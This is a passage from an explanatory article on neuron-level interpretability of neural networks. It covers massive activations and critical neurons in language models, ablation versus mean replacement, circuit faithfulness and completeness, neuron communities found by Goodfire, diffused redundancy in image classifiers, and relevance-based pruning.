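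Qin and colleagues note that their critical neurons are in the same kind of matrix as super weights, but argue that the neurons aren't merely outliers in scale, because the collapse is the same at three levels of numerical precision. This rules out rounding errors as the cause, but not massive activations, which are just as large at any precision. Their score also measures absolute changes, so it is biased towards neurons with very large activations.

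*House of Cards* (2024) finds that massive activations originate among the hidden activations of a feed-forward layer. What triggers them depends on the model. In Mistral-7B, they appear at the special start-of-text token if there is one, and otherwise at the first full stop. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also identifies one layer where they emerge, and finds that the affected token's vector then stays much the same from layer to layer, even for very different texts. Making that vector less rigid improved performance on several tasks.

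Sun and colleagues have the best evidence for why massive activations exist. Attention divides a fixed total among the tokens, and after the massive activations appear, most of it goes to the tokens that carry them. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models use these tokens to add a constant to the result of attention. When they trained models with extra parameters that supplied such a constant, massive activations did not develop. So the models do need the constant, but massive activations are only one way to provide it.

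Zeroing the largest weights doesn't break every model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that it had no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B, although Qwen's largest weights were larger than those in OLMo-1B, where super weights are critical. This doesn't show that the Qwen model is safe from collapse, since Qin and colleagues found 11 critical neurons in its instruction-tuned version.

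### Breaking a network and deciding its output

A television needs its fuse to work, even though the fuse doesn't determine which channel is showing. Similarly, if removing the critical neurons breaks a network, that doesn't show whether they help determine the next word or only keep the computation within its normal range.

The damaged models' output favours the second answer. After Qin and colleagues masked seven neurons in Llama-3.3-70B, the model answered five different questions, including ones about the capital of France and the largest planet, with strings of slashes. If those neurons had held the evidence for "Paris", masking them should have produced another city or a vague reply.

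Some of the perplexities are also worse than uniform guessing would produce. Gemma-7B chooses among about 256,000 tokens, so assigning every token equal probability would give a perplexity of 256,000. A perplexity of 6 × 10²¹ means that the damaged model confidently predicts the wrong tokens.

The benchmark scores fit this too. Three masked models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on seven benchmarks, including one with four-option questions, where guessing would score about 25 percent. The coding test only checked whether the reply contained code, and the multilingual mathematics test only checked for signs of mathematical reasoning. A zero on these tests means that the model no longer produced usable text, and is little evidence of which knowledge the neurons held.

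A model can lose the ability to answer benchmark questions and still predict text nearly as well as before. When *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* masked the keystones of Qwen3-8B, all four benchmark scores fell to zero, but perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5.

In their most informative experiment, Qin and colleagues multiplied the critical neurons' activations by different factors instead of only setting them to zero. The table gives the resulting perplexities.

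| Activations multiplied by | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3.85 million | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |

Halving these neurons' activations did little harm, so their exact values are not very important. Reversing their sign did much less damage than removing them. In Llama, perplexity was about 150,000 times lower with reversed activations than with none. This suggests that the neurons don't supply evidence for the right word, because reversing them would then turn it into evidence against that word, which should do more harm than removing it.

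The way language models rescale their vectors may explain why size matters more than sign. Before each attention and feed-forward step, Llama models divide a token's vector by its root mean square,

$$\mathrm{RMS}(h)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}h_i^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. In LLaMA2-7B, $d$ is 4,096 and the two largest massive activations average 2,557 and −1,507. These two alone give a root mean square of about 46, so an ordinary coordinate of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004. Almost nothing remains of the token's own content, and later layers receive nearly the same vector whatever the text. Without the massive activations, the divisor would be far smaller, and the ordinary coordinates would suddenly become large. Squaring removes the sign, so reversing a massive activation leaves the divisor unchanged.

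Lu and colleagues' experiment on the vision encoder comes closer to testing what decides the output, because the model still wrote fluently but described the wrong things. It is harder to tell a changed decision from a general breakdown in an image classifier, because even a broken classifier always names one of its classes.

### Zero or the average

Setting a neuron to zero can push a network into a state that never occurred in training. Zero is an ordinary value for a ReLU neuron that is usually inactive. But the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141 across texts, so zero is 18 standard deviations from the mean. In LLaMA2-13B, zero is 88 standard deviations from the mean.

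Sun and colleagues compared both replacement values in these two models. They changed the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear, then ran the rest of the network as normal.

| | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
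| Set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Accuracy is the average over five tests, on which guessing would give about 40 percent. Zeroing the massive activations therefore left the models about as accurate as guessing, while replacing them with their averages had almost no effect. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. So the models need these activations to be present, but make almost no use of the small differences in their values between texts.

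*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* concludes that Llama 3.1 8B needs the precise values of its 90 keystone neurons at each token. When the paper replaced these neurons' activations with their averages over a response, all four benchmark scores still fell to zero. The scores also fell to zero when it used their activations at the first generated token.

However, Sun and colleagues replaced a few numbers at the tokens where they normally occur, while *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* froze 90 neurons, including some in attention, at one value each throughout the response. Later layers may depend on even small variations in a neuron's value, and the effects of freezing many neurons at once can add up. Freezing 90 random neurons at their averages would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that control.

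Other evidence also suggests that the keystones do more than keep the model running. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mathematics problems while updating only the weights of its keystone neurons. The model's score on school mathematics rose from 29 to 50 percent, whereas updating all the weights raised it to 45 percent. Small changes to the keystones can therefore alter the model's answers. But without a comparison with updating an equal number of random neurons, it isn't clear that the keystones are special in this respect.

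Replacing a neuron's activation with its average can mislead too. If the activation is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the rest, the average is 5, a value the neuron never has. To test whether a neuron helps choose between two answers, a researcher can instead give it the activation it has on an input with the other answer. If the output switches to that answer, the neuron helps decide it.

### Backups and self-repair

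Besides overstating how much fuse-like neurons decide, ablation understates how much a neuron contributes if the network has a backup that takes over when the neuron is removed. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer changed its output to compensate. The later layer changes because the earlier one is missing, as neuron B did in the Shapley example, whereas in ordinary redundancy several parts do the same job all the time. Activation times gradient would give such a backup a score close to zero while the original is working.

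Qin and colleagues' work on critical neurons shows that ablating one neuron at a time can fail badly as a test. The researchers tested every combination of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, whose normal perplexity is 17.9.

| Neurons masked | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1.59 million |

If the effects of masking each neuron alone multiplied, masking all four would give a perplexity of 19.6. The actual perplexity was about 80,000 times higher. The slightly larger Llama-3.2-3B behaved similarly, with a perplexity of 13.4 to 13.7 after masking one neuron and 387,000 after masking all four.

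The Shapley value assigns these neurons much more importance than masking them one at a time does. In the 1B model, masking all four raises log10 perplexity by 4.95, while masking any one alone raises it by only 0.005 to 0.013. A neuron's Shapley value within this group is the increase it adds when masked, averaged over all the orders in which the four can be masked. This value is between 1.23 and 1.25 for each neuron, about 90 to 260 times the increase from masking that neuron alone.

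Qin and colleagues interpret the sudden collapse as evidence of a tightly connected circuit, but rescaling might explain it more simply. Suppose four neurons each contribute a coordinate of 1,000 to a vector with 2,048 coordinates. The root mean square, which is the divisor in rescaling, is 44 with all four neurons, 38 with three, 31 with two and 22 with one. It becomes small only when the last one is removed, because any one of them is large enough to keep it high. The collapse could therefore be abrupt even if no neuron responds to the loss of another. Qin and colleagues did not measure the divisor in this way, so this remains a hypothesis.

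Whatever the mechanism, a ranking based on single ablations would place these four neurons far too low. Liu, Wang and Li produced the ranking curve for rare words by ablating one neuron at a time. Such a curve can reveal neurons that matter on their own, but it would miss neurons that can compensate for one another.

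## Running a network on a few of its neurons

Ablating a group of neurons can show that a network depends on it. To test whether the group is also enough by itself, researchers leave it working, ablate the other neurons and check whether the output stays the same. A television's fuse would fail this test, because the television also needs a tuner to show a channel. Researchers call a group of components that produces one behaviour, together with the connections between them, a circuit.

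### Faithfulness and completeness

Arora and colleagues judge a circuit by two scores that are standard in this field. Both start from a number $m$ that measures the behaviour. For verb agreement, $m$ is the model's output for the right verb form minus its output for the wrong one, such as "have" minus "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers measure $m$ in four conditions: with the whole model working ($M$), with only the circuit working ($C$), with everything except the circuit working ($\bar C$), and with all the neurons under test ablated ($\varnothing$). To ablate a neuron, they set its activation to its average. The scores are

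$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

with each $m$ averaged over the test sentences. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (The name is confusing, because a *low* completeness score means that the circuit is complete.)

Suppose $m$ is 5 in the whole model and 1 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. If the rest of the model alone gives 1.2, the circuit's completeness is 0.2/4, or 0.05.

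Measuring faithfulness alone would miss backup neurons. In the earlier example, neuron A adds 3 to the performance and neuron B adds 2, but only when A is missing. A circuit of just A has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But when A is ablated, B provides 2 of the original 3, so completeness is 0.67. Adding B to the circuit lowers completeness to 0.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out neurons that oppose the answer. In the two-neuron network with contributions of 6 and −2, keeping the first neuron and zeroing the other gives an output of 6 instead of 4, a faithfulness of 1.5. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, point out that such values can hide poor ones when a benchmark averages faithfulness over circuits of many sizes. The benchmark they examine also gives most of the weight to large circuits. Adding components in random order scores about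 0.25 on it, because faithfulness has to reach 1 once the circuit includes everything. They propose a measure called compactness, which counts how often the right answer still scores higher than the wrong one and puts circuit size on a logarithmic scale. This scale is better for testing whether a few neurons are enough, because growing a circuit from 0.1 to 1 percent of the components counts as much as growing it from 10 to 100 percent.

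### Two hundred neurons for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of sentence, from simple ones ("The parents are") to ones with a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like does"). For each kind, they ranked the feed-forward neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, then tested the top neurons on 40 other pairs. When they ranked the neurons with RelP, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

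The model has 32 layers of 14,336 such neurons, or 458,752 in total, so 200 is about 0.04 percent of them. The number of distinct neurons may be below 200, because the same neuron at two different words counts as two.

This is far below twenty percent, but the test requires very little of the neurons. The attention layers work normally throughout. The ablated neurons keep their average activations, which contain whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, and $m$ compares only two forms of one verb. The 200 neurons therefore have to supply little more than whether the verb should be singular or plural. The circuit could get a perfect score even if the model, run this way, preferred another word to both verb forms.

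Circuits of output channels need a hundred times as many units as circuits of hidden neurons. Each layer has 3.5 times as many hidden neurons as output channels, so the gap is about 350-fold as a percentage of the available units. Arora and colleagues measured the hundredfold gap with integrated gradients, but the figure of 200 hidden neurons for agreement comes from RelP, so one can't multiply the two to conclude that agreement takes 20,000 output channels.

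The result surprised people in the field because many had given up on neurons as units and were using sparse autoencoders instead. These are extra networks that re-express a layer's activations as a few active "features" from a much larger learned set. With integrated gradients, circuits made of these features were still somewhat smaller than circuits made of neurons, but with RelP the difference disappeared.

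A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to get a faithfulness above 0.8.

They also looked at a task with more steps, answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas to Austin. 257 neurons each had a relevance of at least 0.5 percent of the total output for the model's top five tokens. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, rescaling one neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the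 capital to the state in most cases.

Control of this kind is a weaker property than sufficiency, because one neuron can push the answer from "Austin" to "Texas" without containing information about either.

### Groups that recur across millions of prompts

Researchers chose to study agreement and state capitals partly because they expected to find tidy circuits for these tasks. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, started without a list of tasks. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, its researchers searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together.

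1. *Score the neurons.* They ran the model on ten million prompts, which were passages from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. At the end of each passage, they scored the neurons by activation times gradient for the model's favourite next token, ignored the sign, and noted the top five in each layer.
2. *Link them.* They linked two neurons if both appeared in these lists for the same prompts far more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
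3. *Group them.* An algorithm divided the resulting graph into tightly linked groups, or "communities", at six settings from coarse to fine. The researchers kept groups of up to 128 neurons and set aside 17 "always on" neurons that appeared in the lists for more than a fifth of all prompts.
4. *Test the groups.* They ablated neurons at the final token of ten million new prompts and measured how much the prediction changed.

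For the last step they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities $p$ and the new ones $q$,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

where $t$ runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero if the prediction hasn't changed. If the model was originally certain of one token, it equals $-\ln q$ for that token, so a divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability has fallen to 82 percent, and 0.7 means that it has halved.

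A group "explains" a prompt if it passes three tests within the same set of layers:

- Zeroing the group changes the prediction by at least 0.7.
- Zeroing all the feed-forward neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, also changes it by at least 0.7.
- Zeroing everything in those layers except the group and the always-on neurons changes it by no more than 0.2.

The test on whole layers is there because some layers hardly affect some predictions, and any group of neurons in such a layer would look sufficient.

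Groups of up to 128 neurons explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3 percent of the new prompts. A single group explained the contributions of at least four layers on 8.7 percent of the prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3 percent. Groups of up to 16 neurons still explained at least one layer's contribution on 6.7 percent.

Goodfire's researchers compared this with a random baseline in a smaller run on a million prompts. They shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping each group's size and layers the same. The shuffled groups explained 2.9 percent of prompts, compared with 9.9 percent for the real ones. The baseline may be this high because a single influential neuron can pass the tests in one layer regardless of which neurons it's grouped with. If so, single neurons also account for some of the real groups' coverage.

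"Explained" has a narrow meaning here. When a group passes in one layer, the other 31 layers still have all of their roughly 444,000 neurons, so the 10.3 percent is not the share of prompts on which the whole model could run on only 128 neurons.

The design does, however, prevent a group of neurons from passing the sufficiency test merely by keeping the model running. The researchers leave the always-on neurons on during this test, and they ablate neurons only at the final token, which leaves the massive activations at the start of a text intact.

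Most of the groups do something simple. A language model sorted them by function and put 42 percent under common phrases, such as "each other". Another 20 percent suppress a particular word. Grammar accounted for 3 percent of the groups but 15 percent of the explained prompts, because rules like agreement apply often. Retrieval and computation made up 4 percent of the groups and 3 percent of the prompts. One of these groups has 42 neurons and handles multiplication. Without it, the network completed "799 = 17 x" with 43 instead of 47.

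### Six neurons for "an"

The most thoroughly tested group promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". It has six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. To check that the group works for "an" in general, the researchers took 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed its tests on them, and ablated neurons in those six layers.

| Neurons zeroed in the six layers | Median divergence | Average change in the favourite token's probability |
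|---|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The most likely token initially had an average probability of 0.57. Zeroing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. Ten of the 86,016 neurons in these layers therefore account for almost all of the layers' contribution on a typical prompt ending in "an".

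Removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing them along with all the neurons around them. When only the six are removed, the remaining neurons may still promote words that fit the meaning, with nothing left to check the first letter. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction was "essential", but without the six neurons it was "crucial".

The researchers then took 100 prompts on which the group had passed and tested all 64 combinations of its members. In each test, they kept the chosen members and the always-on neurons, and set every other neuron in the six layers to zero. The table identifies each member by its layer.

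| Members kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 14 only | 0.68 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one of the six neurons does not harm the model. Neither does removing four, if the neurons in layers 5 and 14 remain, but removing those two and the one in layer 12 seriously harms it. Goodfire's researchers call this redundant voting, meaning that the neurons push in the same direction with unequal strength, and several combinations of them are strong enough on their own.

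Two neurons are enough to produce the behaviour, although six take part and no single one is necessary. A ranking based on removing one neuron at a time would give all six a score close to zero, as it did for the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. Other groups depend more on individual neurons. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

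The Goodfire team warn that their coverage figure isn't an upper limit. The search can miss a group because the prompts contain too few examples of its behaviour, because the attribution scores miss its neurons, or because the algorithm splits it up. At each setting, the algorithm also assigns every neuron to only one group, although a neuron may well take part in several behaviours. The search also covers only the final token. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 at those tokens and others may add them at the "=", but the method can find only the neurons active at the "=".

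### A circuit that shrinks during training

The number of neurons a behaviour needs also depends on the stage of training. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed verb agreement through the training of a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and ten smaller ones that differed in their random starting points. They used sentences like "The key to the cabinet is".

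Their test of sufficiency swaps activations instead of ablating everything outside the circuit. The model reads "The key to the cabinet", but the circuit's components get the activations they have on "The keys to the cabinet". If the circuit is sufficient, the model should now prefer "are". In the fully trained billion-parameter model, the right verb form has an average advantage of 3.48 in log probability. A complete switch would turn that into −3.48. Swapping the final circuit's activations gave −2.29, so the circuit is

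$$\frac{3.48-(-2.29)}{3.48-(-3.48)}=83\text{ percent}$$

sufficient. Setting its activations to their averages reduced the advantage to 0.76, which makes the circuit 78 percent necessary.

The models learned agreement within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, and their accuracy changed little afterwards, but the neurons responsible for it kept changing. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject noun with RelP and estimated how many they needed to reach 50 percent on both tests. The number tended to fall unevenly during the first half of training and then level off. In the billion-parameter model, for example, the estimates were 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In two of the ten smaller models, the number rose sharply at the points where training had become unstable.

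A model can therefore do the same task about equally well with twice or half as many neurons. The route through the model also changed during training. Early on, two attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) carried the subject's number (singular or plural) to the verb, but at the end a different head carried most of this information. Many of the same neurons stayed involved and switched to the new head.

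The final circuit contains one attention head and 18 of the model's 131,072 feed-forward neurons. Yao and colleagues built it partly by hand, starting with 21 candidate neurons and dropping three that made little difference. It also worked on real sentences from Wikipedia, where it was 73 percent necessary and 82 percent sufficient.

The attention head accounts for much of the effect. By itself it was 67 percent necessary and 68 percent sufficient, and adding the 18 neurons raised those scores by only 11 and 15 points. Ten of the neurons come before the head and send their information through it, so swapping the head's activations also swaps much of what those neurons contributed. The scores therefore can't be divided neatly between the head and the neurons, but saying that 18 neurons control agreement would leave out the most important component.

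### Keeping the strongest neurons on every token

Circuits for agreement preserve one choice between two words. It is much harder for a model to predict ordinary text as well as before with only a few of its neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests this as part of a broader argument that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable.

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its feed-forward layers consists of many small networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them on each token. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons together. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 with the strongest activations on each token (7.8 percent) and zeroed the rest, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They didn't change one expert that is active on every token, so each layer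 used more than 320 neurons.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 models and looked for the share of neurons that keeps the rise in loss at 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. Szatkowski and colleagues found the same trend in that family with a different test. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the *number* it needed per token was about twenty times as high. Whether large models count as sparser depends on which of these one cares about.

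Some of these shares fall between twenty and thirty percent, but they don't support the claim that a fixed minority of neurons dominates, because the test reselects the strongest neurons for every token.

### When random neurons do as well

All the results so far depend on choosing the right neurons, but in image classifiers a random choice can be nearly as good. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), Nanda, Speicher and colleagues took networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs and kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer. They trained a new output layer on these neurons for a different task, such as recognising flowers, and left the rest of the network unchanged. With a random 20 percent of the neurons in ResNet50's last hidden layer, accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 was within 5 percent of the whole layer's.

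The table gives the share of randomly chosen neurons that was enough for 90 percent of the full layer's accuracy.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 20% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 10% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
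| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |

Different random subsets of the same size gave almost the same accuracy. If a few neurons held most of the useful information, accuracy would have depended heavily on whether the subset included them. Nanda and colleagues call this diffused redundancy, because redundant information is spread throughout the layer.

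The share of neurons needed depends on the task and on the width of the layer. The two tasks with about 100 classes needed far more neurons than the others. When Nanda and colleagues retrained a network with a narrower last layer, it had much less redundancy. They also warn that running on a subset can make accuracy more uneven between classes, which average accuracy doesn't reveal.

A simple case shows why a few randomly chosen neurons can be enough. Suppose each of the 100 neurons in a layer carries a different mixture of two quantities, $x$ and $y$. One neuron's activation is $x+y$, another's is $2x+y$, another's is $x+3y$, and so on. Any two of them are enough to work out both quantities. If the first two have activations of 5 and 7, $x$ must be 2 and $y$ must be 3. So any 2 percent of the neurons contain all the information in the layer.

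But this result depends on the new output layer. The original layer may add up small contributions from all 100 neurons, and so give the wrong answer if 98 of them were removed. Nanda and colleagues show that a random subset contains enough information for a new task. Faithfulness measures whether a subset is enough for the network with its original weights, so a subset can easily pass one test and fail the other.

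### Neurons or directions

The layer with $x$ and $y$ has 100 neurons but only two independent quantities. Principal component analysis finds such quantities by identifying the weighted combination of all the neurons that varies most from input to input, then the combination that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Each combination, called a principal component, is a direction in the space of possible activations.

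*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an early image classifier. In the first fully connected layer, 42 components accounted for 80 percent of the variance in the activations, while it took the 2,782 most variable of the layer's 4,096 neurons to account for the same share.

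Principal components had to account for at least as much variance as the same number of neurons, because the method picks the combinations of neurons with the most variance. If two neurons have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the first component accounts for 95 percent of the total variance and either neuron alone for 50 percent. The size of the gap is still informative, because it shows that the neurons' activations are strongly correlated.

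In AlexNet, it took 68 percent of the layer's neurons to account for 80 percent of the variance, so by this measure a minority of neurons hardly dominates it. It would take 80 percent of the neurons if they all varied equally, and 55 percent if their variances were spread evenly between zero and some maximum.

A neuron can vary a lot without affecting the answer, however, so Dey and colleagues also ablated components and neurons in order of variance. In most of AlexNet's layers, removing the top components damaged accuracy more than removing the same number of top neurons. They didn't rank the neurons by relevance, and doing so might have narrowed the gap. In the AlexNet that Xie and colleagues tested, only about 30 percent of a layer's neurons were needed to reach 80 percent of the output score. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but it makes sense that fewer neurons contribute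 to one answer than vary over a thousand classes of photographs.

### Why narrow behaviours can be sparse in a spread-out network

Choosing between "is" and "are" takes one piece of information, which a single direction can carry. Yao and colleagues found such a direction in the 256-dimensional output of the attention head they studied. Swapping the activation along it had about as much effect as swapping all 256 dimensions (71 percent sufficiency against 68). A handful of neurons can produce one number, but telling 102 kinds of flowers apart takes many numbers at once, and the last layer of an image classifier has to hold enough of them for every picture it may get.

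The same layer can show both patterns. If a layer of 1,000 neurons supported 100 behaviours, each with its own group of ten neurons carrying the same signal, 1 percent of the neurons would be enough for any one behaviour. A random 200 neurons would still carry some trace of about 89 of the 100 behaviours, because the chance of losing all ten neurons in a given group is about $0.8^{10}$, or 11 percent. A newly trained output layer could amplify the remaining signals and do well on a task that draws on many of the behaviours. With the original weights, each behaviour would get only about a fifth of its usual signal.

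Small groups of neurons for single behaviours also add up quickly. If every behaviour needed 200 neurons that no other behaviour used, 2,300 behaviours would take up all the feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. At one of its six settings, Goodfire's search found 5,281 groups that each explained at least ten new prompts.

Knowledge of facts seems to be less concentrated than grammar. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched off neurons in language models and found that they usually had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong. The neurons involved generally stood for something related to the fact. For example, one neuron in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper.

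This bears on an older dispute about why neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic examples and that most neurons have an understandable role. Even if that is right, a few neurons need not dominate, since Shone and Dunlap's facts can be read neuron by neuron and still depend on many neurons.

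For about nine in ten prompts, Goodfire found no small group of neurons that explained even one layer. Some of the predictions on those prompts may depend on small groups that the search missed, and others on thousands of neurons that each contribute a little.

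## What pruning shows

Pruning means permanently deleting parts of a trained network, usually to make it smaller or faster. It directly tests whether an engineer can delete 70 percent of a network's neurons when the other 30 percent hold most of the relevance. The results depend heavily on how many different things the network still has to do and on whether anyone retrains it afterwards.

### How low-relevance neurons can decide the answer

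Suppose a layer of ten neurons feeds two outputs, "cat" and "dog". Three large neurons respond to fur, ears and whiskers, and together they add 8 to "cat" and 9 to "dog". The other seven together add 2 to "cat" and nothing to "dog". The totals are 10 and 9, so the network's answer is "cat", and the three large neurons account for 80 percent of the relevance for that answer. If an engineer deletes the other seven, "cat" falls to 8 while "dog" stays at 9, so the answer changes to "dog".

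This happens because relevance for "cat" counts all the support for "cat", including features that support "dog" just as well. If we score the neurons on the difference between the two outputs instead, the three large neurons get −1 and the seven small ones get +2.

Small contributions can also add up. In a layer of 1,000 neurons with exponentially distributed relevance, each of the 700 least relevant neurons has at most about 0.12 percent of the total, but together they have 34 percent.

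Pruning can also remove neurons that matter for rare inputs, because engineers usually average relevance over a set of reference inputs first. Specialised neurons, like the one in Llama 3.1 8B for sums ending in 2, then rank low and are among the first removed.

Finally, errors compound through the layers. If pruning leaves each layer with 80 percent of the signal it should pass on, about 11 percent is left after ten layers ($0.8^{10}$). This can change which output is largest, because real losses are uneven and the constant terms that each layer adds don't shrink with the signal.

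### Pruning image classifiers by relevance

Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, were the first to use LRP to choose what to prune. They worked with image classifiers and removed whole filters, each of which produces one channel. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run some reference images through the network and pass relevance back from the correct class. Every image starts with a relevance of 1, so images that the network is sure about don't count for more. The LRP rule they chose follows only positive contributions.
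2. Add up the relevance of each filter.
3. Remove the lowest-scoring filters, 5 percent of the original number at a time, along with their connections.
4. Retrain the remaining network if there is enough data, then start again from step 1.

The table gives the accuracy of two networks after pruning with retraining. Both had learned to classify ImageNet photographs before Yeom and colleagues adapted them to smaller tasks.

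| Network and task | Filters removed | Accuracy before | Pruned by LRP | Pruned by weight size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 15 kinds of scene | 55% | 88.6% | 84.0% | 82.1% |
| VGG-16, cats and dogs | 60% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| VGG-16, 102 kinds of flower | 70% | 82.3% | 74.6% | 71.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 91.0% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| ResNet-50, 15 kinds of scene | 55% | 88.3% | 85.4% | 80.2% |
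| ResNet-50, cats and dogs | 60% | 98.4% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Removing more than half the filters lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 4.6 percentage points on images of scenes and of cats and dogs, but removing 70 percent lowered it by nearly 8 points on images of flowers. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose, perhaps because pruning removed filters for ImageNet classes that the new task doesn't include. In VGG-16, it made little difference whether filters were chosen by LRP or by weight size, since retraining can recover much of the accuracy lost to a poor choice.

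How much computation pruning saves depends on which filters are removed as well as how many. On the scenes task, removing 55 percent of VGG-16's filters using LRP cut its computation by 55 percent. Removing the same number using a score based on the product of activation and gradient cut it by 70 percent, because more of those filters came from the early layers, where each filter requires more computation.

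Yeom and colleagues also pruned without retraining. They first deleted the network's outputs for every class except cats and dogs, then pruned it using ten reference images of each. They report that accuracy stayed close to 100 percent even after they had removed nearly all the convolutional filters. But telling cats from dogs is much easier than recognising the thousand classes the network was built for.

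Later results without retraining are less impressive. In *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) searched for the version of LRP that best preserved accuracy during pruning. Their models included a vision transformer, ViT-B-16, and the test tasks used three ImageNet classes. The table gives the largest share of units they could remove while keeping 95 percent of the original accuracy, with a margin of 3 points either way.

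| Units removed | Tuned LRP | Yeom and colleagues' LRP rule | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 filters | 26% | 21% | 7% | 6% |
| ResNet-18 filters | 41% | 18% | 20% | 5% |
| ResNet-50 filters | 45% | 27% | 15% | 5% |
| ViT-B-16 neurons | 57% | 48% | 33% | 26% |
| ViT-B-16 attention heads | 66% | 44% | 39% | 47% |

The ranking clearly matters, since random pruning did far worse everywhere except on the attention heads. But no row reaches 70 percent, even with only three classes to tell apart. When the networks had to recognise all 1,000 classes, ResNet-18 and a version of VGG-16 could lose only a couple of percent of their filters before accuracy suffered, while the transformer could lose about 20 percent. How much an engineer can remove therefore depends as much on the task as on the network.

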